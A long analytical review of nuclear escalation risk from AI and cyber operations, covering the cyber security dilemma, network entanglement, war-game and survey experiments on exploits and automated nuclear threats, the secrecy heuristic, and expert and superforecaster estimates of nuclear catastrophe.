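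The best evidence on China is indirect. China, like the United States, has publicly agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. The PLA has also long promised in its newspaper that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks it may no longer be able to keep that promise. Probasco and colleagues suggest one reason for doubt: the PLA is interested in AI advice partly because it does not trust its own officers' decisions. The documents they studied are unlikely to reveal much about nuclear command, because any requests for such work would probably be classified.

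Independent testing does not fill the gaps in open sources and press reports. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy, which they define to include the use of force. They argue that in this field "the most consequential deployments are the least visible", because neither governments nor their suppliers gain from disclosing failures.

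A government could keep AI out of its nuclear systems and still base a nuclear decision on a chatbot's mistake. The false report about the Chinese ship went through ordinary intelligence channels, which also supply presidents with information during a nuclear crisis. Even a complete list of the AI in nuclear command systems would not cover this risk.

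## Doctrine, war games and surveys: how rivals interpret what they cannot see

Governments know more than outside analysts about their rivals' secret programmes, but they too have to guess at much of what is hidden. They act on those guesses by moving missiles, raising alerts or breaking into networks, and their rivals then have to interpret these acts. Political scientists have described several ways this could go wrong and have tested some of them with war games and surveys, but they have few real cases to study. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, an essay published during Joe Biden's presidency, noted that there was no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

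### Why spying looks like preparation for attack

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). A state that fears an attack may break into its rival's networks to look for signs of one. If the rival finds the intruder, it cannot easily tell whether the purpose is to watch the network or to disable it. Spying and sabotage both require a way in, stolen passwords and a hidden program that survives a restart. Sabotage also requires getting in well before the attack, so an early break-in could serve either purpose.

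*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which Buchanan wrote with Fiona Cunningham, distinguishes two ways cyber intrusions could lead to war between the United States and China. A state might strike first because it correctly detects preparations for a cyberattack, or because it mistakes spying for such preparations. Analysts worry most about a state discovering an intruder in its nuclear command and control during a crisis.

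States often plan for the worst case, and this can be rational even when the worst case is unlikely. Suppose a state finds an intruder in its networks and considers moving its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. In this invented example, moving them does the state 1 unit of harm, losing the ability to retaliate would do 100, and moving the missiles would fully protect them. The state should move them if it sees more than a 1% chance that the intruder is preparing an attack. Even a government that is 95% sure the intruder is only spying would therefore move its missiles, and the rival might see this as preparation for a strike.

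Spying can also prevent misunderstandings. The *Introduction* notes that cyber espionage may give a state a better understanding of its opponent's intentions before and during a crisis. A government that reads its rival's orders and finds no plan to attack has a reason to wait. But the spying reassures only the state doing it and alarms the target.

### One intrusion from both sides

State A's intelligence service might break into a satellite ground station in state B to read reports about conventional missile units. The station also carries warnings of nuclear attack, which A has no interest in.

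| What A does and why | What B sees |
|---|---|
| Plants a hidden program to copy reports on conventional missiles | An unknown program on a computer that carries nuclear warnings |
| Adds a second way in, in case it loses the first | An intruder who intends to stay and could delete data |
| Logs in more often once a crisis starts, because its leaders want news | Activity that rises as the danger of war rises |
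| Deletes its tools when it suspects that B is looking for them | Files disappearing from the warning system |

Each of A's decisions makes sense for a spy, but the right-hand column could equally describe the last days before an attack. If a spy and a saboteur would have left the same traces, B cannot tell from them which it is dealing with and has to rely on its existing opinion of A, which is likely to be at its worst during a crisis.

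B may keep quiet about discovering A's intrusion so that it can watch the intruder or protect the method that found it. This silence can lead A to overestimate the chance that B is planning an attack. Suppose A puts that chance at 2% before B moves its missiles into the field, and thinks B would move them 90% of the time if it were planning an attack. If A knows that B has found the intrusion, it may think that a B with no plan to attack would still move them 30% of the time out of fear, and its estimate should rise to about 6%. If A thinks the intrusion is still secret, it can see little reason for a peaceful B to move its missiles. If it puts the chance of such a move at 5%, its estimate should rise to about 27%.

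### Networks with conventional and nuclear jobs

The ground station in the example serves both conventional and nuclear forces, an arrangement James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls entanglement. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack the other's sensors and communications to win the conventional fighting. If these also serve nuclear forces, the victim could gradually lose its nuclear warning or command links without the attacker intending it. Acton stressed that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could also escalate a war in this way, a possibility he said scholars had scarcely considered since the Cold War.

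*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three more dangers, all specific to cyber operations. The victim could mistake spying for an attack or blame the wrong country for a third party's operation, and malware could spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one. Acton also pointed out that fear of cyberattacks could push a state towards early nuclear use even if the attacks would not have worked.

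Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the effect of separating the two kinds of system depends on the shape of the network. She compares networks that have a few large hubs with networks that have many small ones and several routes between them.

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small hubs, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Greatest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Greatest risk of accidental nuclear use |
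| Separate from conventional forces | Greatest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Hardest to disable, but slow and expensive |

If one separate hub controls a country's nuclear forces, an attacker who knows this can be fairly confident of what disabling it would do, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If the network has many hubs and routes, the attacker cannot be sure that an attack would work, but the network's own operators may not understand how a fault would spread. American early warning used to rely on a few satellites that rarely supported conventional operations. According to Schneider, it now combines many sensors, so losing one matters less, but the large centres that process the data serve both conventional and nuclear users.

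Her table sets out hypotheses drawn from network theory, and outsiders cannot test them well because states keep detailed plans of these networks secret. The rival lacks the plans too, so it might attack a hub that it wrongly believes to be purely conventional, or hold back because it overestimates the number of backup routes.

According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, further entanglement appears inevitable. It cites, among other examples, Operation Spider Web, in which Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons as well as the conventional missiles Russia was firing at Ukraine. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so an attack that damages nuclear forces does not always set off the process Acton fears. But Russia could see what the drones had hit and that the raid had ended, whereas the victim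 of a cyberattack may not know what was damaged or whether the attack is over.

### American and Chinese accounts of each other

Official documents give some idea of how the United States and China interpret each other's programmes. In February 2024 American agencies and their counterparts in four allied countries warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. Because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the link to China to win bigger budgets.

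The American inference seems reasonable for a water company, which has few secrets a foreign government would want, but it would not work for nuclear command and control, where spies and saboteurs would target the same computers.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, says that network reconnaissance and network attack use essentially the same techniques, and that an operator can switch from one to the other with a simple command. An American officer who read this would have reason to treat every Chinese cyber spy as a potential attacker. A Chinese reader could apply the same reasoning to the American operations that Snowden exposed.

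China and the United States also describe each other as seeking superiority. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority and of undermining strategic stability by expanding its nuclear, space, cyber and missile defence forces. The American intelligence agencies' March 2025 threat assessment said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Both governments also use these documents to influence other governments and win support at home, so the documents are weak evidence of what officials privately believe.

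Purchasing documents are probably more candid, because officials write them to obtain equipment. Probasco and colleagues found in such documents that the PLA was buying AI partly because it distrusted its own officers. An American planner who saw only the systems might conclude that China was confident in its AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests how such errors could change over time. Horowitz expects many military uses of AI to begin with a "hype period", when people overestimate how well a system works, and later to pass through a "trust gap", when they underestimate it. Rivals may be at different stages, so a state could stop trusting its own faulty system while its rival was still preparing for war on the assumption that the system worked as advertised.

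### A war game about hidden break-ins

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested three competing theories about how fear and misjudgement affect behaviour. The first is that uncertainty about a break-in might frighten leaders into firing first. The second is that it might make them cautious, and the third is that the danger might come instead from leaders who are too confident in their own cyber weapons.

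The researchers recruited 580 people, who played in 115 teams at eleven locations, including military colleges, universities and a virtual site. About 71% of the players were American, and most had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

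The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams learned that they had an exploit that could probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had one that could do the same to them. Others were told both things or neither. The cards describing these exploits used almost identical wording, including the warning that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

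| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It has an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither has one | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 29 teams, and about nine teams used nuclear weapons in total. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had one would be below 1 in 500. The other differences in the table are less certain. With groups of this size, a gap in alerts as large as the one in the first scenario would arise by chance about one time in five.

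Players who knew that the neighbour could disable their weapons mostly became more careful. Some said they doubted whether their deterrent still worked. This better fits Gartzke and Lindsay's idea that a target aware of its weakness has a reason to compromise than their warning that it might rush to fire. But it does not rule out a rush to fire. Even if each team in this position had a 10% chance of using nuclear weapons, which would be alarming in a real crisis, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of 29 teams used them.

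Several vulnerable teams took other risks by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planning to automate the launch. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour fired its own or successfully attacked the team's command network. Under that order, an intruder who meant only to disable some computers could have started a nuclear war.

Players trusted their own exploits much more than the cards justified. In the second scenario, 82% of teams used their exploit when only they had one, and 92% did when both sides had one. Just over 30% of teams without an exploit still planned an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command, although nothing in their briefing indicated that they could carry one out. Many players considered such an attack less escalatory than other options because it was covert. In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams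 included an attempt to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on nuclear command, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

In reality, a state with such an exploit would try to keep it secret, as in the bargaining model. Its rival, with no card revealing the exploit, would have no reason to be as cautious as the vulnerable teams were. A real crisis would therefore most likely set a country that behaves like the teams with an exploit against one that behaves like the teams in the scenario where neither side had one. The game did not test this pairing, because no team played against another.

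The researchers made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. They expected cyber operations to have little effect on behaviour, and if they found no effect, they wanted to be sure that a weak exploit was not the reason. The design was sensible for that purpose, but the resulting percentages describe something close to a worst case. The researchers say that such an exploit would be unlikely unless a state had built a highly centralised command network with few backups.

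### Evidence that people respond with restraint

Most other experiments suggest that people respond less aggressively to cyberattacks than to physical attacks. Sarah Kreps and Schneider reached this conclusion in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, they found that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects.

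In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science website, Kreps and Schneider reported on a survey of almost 1,100 Americans. Each respondent read about an attack on American infrastructure, and the researchers varied the method and the damage. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggested that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker.

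In a survey described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), support for retaliation fell when the government was less certain who was responsible for an attack. The 2,025 respondents chose between responses to different attacks. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for another.

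However, Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support retaliating in kind, with a cyberattack for a cyberattack. This fits with Kreps and Schneider's result, since a person can oppose air strikes and still want to hack back. But in an entangled network, even a response in kind could hit a nuclear system by mistake.

The surveys also cover a different problem from the one Buchanan and Acton worry about. Respondents learn that an attack has happened and what damage it did, whereas a government that finds a hidden program in its warning system has suffered no damage yet and must judge whether it soon will. Its public might want it to prevent an attack even if they would forgive one that had already happened.

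Healey and Jervis (2020) offer a way to reconcile the optimists with the pessimists. They argue that cyber conflict can relieve pressure when relations are fairly peaceful, because it lets states respond without killing anyone, but can add to the danger when war seems near. The war game gives this some support. Among teams that had an exploit when their opponent did not, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Datasets of past cyber incidents come mostly from the more peaceful conditions, so the restraint they show may not hold in a nuclear crisis.

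### Why secret information seems more reliable

Leaders in a crisis receive both public and secret information, and may trust the secret kind too much. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they judged government documents to be of higher quality when the researchers described them as secret. In the third, they did the same with a document from the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, and the researchers also tested whether secrecy made people think better of a decision based on that document.

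In one of the experiments, described by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, people read two documents from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. A State Department paper supported intervention, and a National Security Council paper opposed it. The researchers told some people that the first had been classified and others that the second had been. On average, readers rated the information's quality higher when they thought it had been secret, although the text was the same.

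A small bias of this kind can change a decision. Suppose a public report says that a rival's exercise is routine and a secret one says that it is cover for an attack. If each kind of report is right 70% of the time, a reader with no prior opinion should put the chance of an attack at 50%. A reader who thinks the secret report is right 80% of the time would put the chance at 63%.

Secret information is sometimes better, since a stolen order may reveal more than a press release, and professional intelligence analysts may be less swayed by a secrecy label than the people in these experiments. But experience does not remove the bias entirely. The false report about the Chinese ship, on which American forces nearly acted, drew partly on secret intercepts. The bias would also lead officials to undervalue the work of outside analysts.

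### Automated nuclear threats

A government may want its rival to believe that a machine controls its nuclear weapons. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether handing a nuclear launch to a computer would have a similar effect. A human leader might not carry out a suicidal threat, but a computer would, unless someone had programmed it not to.

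Schwartz and Horowitz presented two samples of the British public and 117 members of the British Parliament with a scenario set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he would make the final decision himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

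| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for defying it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| A nuclear accident seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

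The second survey of the public used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs saw both versions in random order because there were too few to divide into groups.

The results for MPs are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia without making them think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought voters would forgive them for backing down from a machine. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three effects on the MPs, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong by luck would be about 6%.

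In the first public sample, support for defying Putin ranged only from 42% to 47% across the versions of the threat. Automating its weapons would therefore give a government only a modest advantage, and would carry a risk of accidental war. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such a system, but they warn that some leaders may be tempted by it.

The scenario also removes the problem of secrecy, because respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that the automated system is switched on. In reality, the agencies might be unable to confirm this without access to the software. A leader could announce a system that did not exist, or switch one on and not be believed. If people thought the announcement had only a 30% chance of being true, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12-point gain in the first survey would fall to about 4 points.

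### What games and surveys can show about leaders

Comparisons between groups are more useful than the percentages. The researchers assigned the cards at random, so the difference between teams with and without an exploit is probably due to the exploit. The 9% rate of nuclear use is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis, because it would change with the scenario, the players and the strength of the exploit.

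Leaders may not react as ordinary people do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites and the public generally respond to an experiment in the same way. But other studies have found fairly large gaps between the two groups in basic willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the MPs differed from the public about whether an automated threat was believable. Some researchers have looked for respondents closer to the armed forces. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran survey experiments on American military cadets.

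War games come closer to a crisis than surveys do, because players argue with colleagues for hours and have to agree on a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran games for American officials during the Cold War, recalled that participants came to see a game as something that was real or could be. But a three-hour game cannot reproduce a fear that builds up over years, as Soviet fear of an American attack did before 1983. It also gives players reliable facts on a card, whereas theories of misperception are largely about leaders who lack such facts. To study misperception directly, researchers would need games in which two opposing teams hold secrets and each sees only part of what the other does.

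Because teams decide as a group, the games may understate the risk of nuclear use by some real governments. One player reported that the rest of the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons, but an American president can order a nuclear launch without the cabinet's agreement.

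## Forecasts and expert estimates of the total risk

A war game can show how players react to a hidden exploit, but it cannot give the probability of a nuclear war over the next 20 years. Researchers who want that figure have to ask people to forecast it. Forecasters can account for every pathway at once, including secret ones, by raising their estimates to cover dangers that nobody has described. Establishing whether they raise them by the right amount is much harder.

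### What experts and superforecasters predicted

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey of this kind, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The experts had at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a graduate degree. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The last column below converts each median to a yearly figure, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

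| Group | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| The public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

Participants with low estimates mostly stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would require attacks on major cities. Those with high estimates pointed to current conflicts, new military technology and the weakening of arms control.

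Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about mistaken nuclear launches than about deliberate attacks. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that, before 2030, a state would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%. For a deliberate nuclear attack, the figures were 1% and 0.5%. How often warning systems fail is one of the things outsiders know least about, so their disagreement is unsurprising. However, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, also by skilled forecasters, rated an accident or false alarm the most likely cause of escalation, and put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%.

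Events will not settle which group is right. The superforecasters gave a 99% chance that no catastrophe would happen by 2045, and the experts gave 95%. If none happens, someone who had considered both groups equally credible should favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

Forecasts also seem to depend less on the exact question than they should. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave a median probability of about 1.8% that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth (around 800 million deaths) by 2050. That is about 0.06% a year, slightly more than the 0.05% in the later survey for a war that might kill only 10 million. The larger death toll cannot be more likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The tournament took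 place in 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may explain part of the inconsistency, but differences of this size between surveys mean little.

The 2045 question covers only part of the total risk, because it leaves out great-power wars with fewer nuclear deaths than it specifies. Most participants worked at universities or think tanks, and very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, although Russia, China and North Korea account for much of the danger.

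### Disagreement about how a crisis would escalate

Experts disagree even when they are asked about a specific crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts, some of them skilled forecasters, considered crises set in 2029 with North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from one level of violence to the next, for example from a nuclear alert to the use of a nuclear weapon in the region.

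The organisers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in the answers. They attribute it mainly to real disagreement about escalation, including which route a crisis would take and whether leaders could stop after the first nuclear use. Disagreements about individual steps also compound when their probabilities are multiplied. If one analyst gives each of five steps a 50% chance and another gives each 20%, their totals are 3.1% and 0.03%, which differ about a hundredfold. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear strike on London would kill a given person there in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

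### AI, cyber operations and the Doomsday Clock

No survey has produced a widely accepted figure for how much of the risk comes from AI or cyber operations, but Williams and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They asked experts and superforecasters how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly assessed AI for nuclear command and suspended high-risk uses. The median expert estimated a 20% reduction, and the median superforecaster 7%. If the policy worked only by keeping dangerous AI out of nuclear command, the median expert's estimate implies that such AI accounts for at least a fifth of the total risk.

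More recent work has mostly avoided estimating the total risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters estimate whether confidence-building measures, such as AI agreements between rivals, would succeed. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how smaller wars could draw in great powers as AI improves. They judge it likely that these wars will speed up military competition in AI.

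The word "likely" comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which it means a 55 to 75% chance. Kempkey and colleagues apply it to the direction of a change and explicitly not to its size. They decline to estimate the risk of great-power war and do not model how their pathways interact. They acknowledge that leaving out these interactions could make the total too low, if the pathways reinforce one another, or too high, if the spread of AI is counted more than once.

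In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred gave quick ratings rather than probabilities. They rated better detection of nuclear launchers, advances in AI, and cyberattack capabilities "medium/high" for both importance and likelihood, and AI in nuclear command "medium" for both. They also removed some of their discussion because publishing it might be hazardous.

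The Doomsday Clock, the best-known judgement of the total risk, does not give a probability. Midnight on the clock stands for catastrophe, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a group that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced that the clock had moved forward from 89 seconds. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) notes that this is the closest it has ever been to midnight. The board's reasons included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation.

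Nobody can convert a four-second move of the Doomsday Clock into a change in the risk of nuclear war, partly because the Clock combines several dangers. It also doesn't track crises as they happen. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when nuclear war was probably much more likely than in an ordinary year.

The Clock reflects a view about how much risk people should tolerate. The Bulletin's head, Alexandra Bell, called the risk of nuclear use "unsustainably and unacceptably high", according to The Weather Network's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026). A superforecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.05% could agree with her, since that chance of 10 million deaths averages 5,000 deaths a year.

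### Models of submarine detection and disarming strikes

Some analysts use physics and engineering to assess whether AI could let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, concludes that it might by the mid-2030s. In the most feasible version, the attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when most missiles are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. The analysis is qualitative because, according to the essay, much of the information needed for a quantitative one is classified or hard to calculate independently.

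| Input | What the essay assumes | Why it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | AI does most programming and office work by the mid-2030s | Secret military models may differ from public ones |
| Submarines | The attacker can find the few at sea | Navies hide how far they can detect and how quiet they are |
| Warning time | Some missiles arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders need at least 15 to respond | Plans for launching on warning are secret |
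| Missile defence | AI makes about 100,000 interceptors in space affordable | Nobody has built anything similar |
| Time to prepare | Two to five years | The defender may notice and respond |

At least one of these inputs already needs updating. The essay expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but as of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Its timetable for software therefore looks too slow, although satellites and interceptors still take years to build and test.

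The answer depends heavily on the secret inputs. Suppose a defender has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each. If that chance is 50%, the attacker destroys all four 6% of the time. At 90% the figure is 66%, and at 99% it is 96%. But the outcomes may well be correlated. If one kind of sensor can detect either all four submarines or none, a 90% chance of finding one could mean nearly a 90% chance of destroying all four. An outsider without the detection data could not tell which figure to use.

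In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI offer a thought experiment in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to use its new Columbia-class missile submarines for decades, but sensors could advance beyond what the submarines' planners expected before the last one enters service. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues do not predict whether or when it will happen. If AI sped up research on quieter submarines and decoys by as much, submarines might stay as hard to find as they are now.

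Williams and colleagues also asked about this danger, and neither the median expert nor the median superforecaster would have changed their forecast of catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect. Forecasters may have expected countermeasures, or thought that other missiles would survive. Their answer does not directly contradict the models, because the question was about detection becoming easier and not about a state finding every submarine.

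Secrecy could lead such models to underestimate or overestimate the risk. An outsider who modelled Soviet submarines in the 1960s from open sources would not have known that the United States was successfully following them, and so would have overestimated their safety. Today an outsider might overestimate the danger because they don't know about a secret countermeasure.

### Does access to secrets improve forecasts?

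Officials with clearances might already have a better estimate that they cannot publish. The cryptographer Martin Hellman called for formal studies of how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail. His call eventually led Congress to order one, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the American military. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), drew on seven months of classified briefings.

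The National Academies committee lists mainly intelligence-driven assessments, war games and structured discussion as methods for assessing nuclear war. US Strategic Command has a framework for assessing the risk that deterrence will fail, and one defence agency uses probabilistic models. The public version of the committee's report gives no total probability. The full version is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a secret estimate exists.

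Officials do make forecasts about particular crises. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, this fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russian troops withdrew that November without being encircled, so nobody can check the forecast.

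The main evidence on whether access to classified information improves forecasts comes from ordinary political questions. From 2013 to 2014, Seth Goldstein, who managed a government forecasting tournament, and his colleagues compared two groups' forecasts on 139 questions. One group was intelligence analysts with security clearances, who traded on an internal prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. The other was volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, an academic team, who had only public information.

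David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post in November 2013, before the study appeared in 2015, that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst who could read secret intercepts. Many people later took this to mean that superforecasters had beaten the intelligence agencies. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research disputed that reading in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), pointing out that the result depends on which forecasts one compares.

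| Good Judgment Project forecast | Result against the intelligence analysts |
|---|---|
| The project's best statistical combination | 34.7% more accurate |
| The project's own prediction market | About equal |
| A simple average of its forecasters | Notably less accurate |

The best method of combining forecasts gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were not adjusted in this way, and their market had few trades. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, defend the 34.7% figure but agree that the study did not test superforecasters separately. They add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he may have seen other data.

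Combining forecasts well therefore seems able to make up for a lack of secret information on questions of this kind, though the study does not show that secret information is useless. A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's post noted that analysts may have traded outside their specialities, and suggested that they may also have trusted secret information too much, as people in the secrecy experiments did.

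Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 written intelligence reports with those of an internal prediction market and found the market more accurate. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five analysts had to convert them into numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, pointed out that the analysts whose personal forecasts were more accurate also produced more accurate readings of the reports, so their own opinions may have affected the numbers.

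In both papers, the forecasters on each side had clearances, so the results provide little evidence of how access to secret reports affects forecasts. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give secret reports to a random half of a group of cleared analysts and combine each half's forecasts by the same method.

### Why the results may not apply to hidden capabilities

Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues note. Tournament questions covered publicly reported events, such as changes of political leader, and forecasters learn from their mistakes when they see the outcomes. Forecasters asked whether a rival has broken into a missile-warning network would have little public evidence to use and may not learn the answer for decades.

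A secret can also matter more on such a question. Suppose that the yearly risk of war is 2% if the network has an intruder and 0.1% if it does not. An outsider who thinks an intrusion is 30% likely should forecast 0.67%. An official who knows whether there is an intruder would forecast 2% or 0.1%, which the outsider could not do, however skilled. Most officials would not know either, because of need-to-know rules. Secret sources can also mislead, as they did for years during the missile gap.

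A good score in a forecasting tournament is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001. That gap is about a twentieth of the gap between forecasts of 30% and 20%, so a person could be wrong about rare events by a factor of five and still be among the best forecasters overall.

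### Why more forecasters may not help

Averaging many forecasts removes the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors that everyone shares. If each of n people has a typical error σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows it as a percentage of one person's typical error.

| People | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
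|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 71% | 95% |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two forecasts with unrelated errors. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of nuclear war, but it is probably substantial, because outside analysts read the same leaks, audits and articles. If none of them knows about an intrusion, recruiting another hundred will not reveal it.

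Such a group may even look more reliable than it is. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 0.15% to 2.3%. This range measures how much they disagreed, but it would not reveal any error they all made.

One method of judging forecasters early could make this worse. Since the answer will not be known until 2045, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the experts' median forecast. The third of experts who predicted it least accurately gave a median probability of 25% for a catastrophe, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. Such scores may help to identify careless answers, but an expert who correctly spotted a danger that colleagues had missed could also score badly by assuming that they had seen it too.

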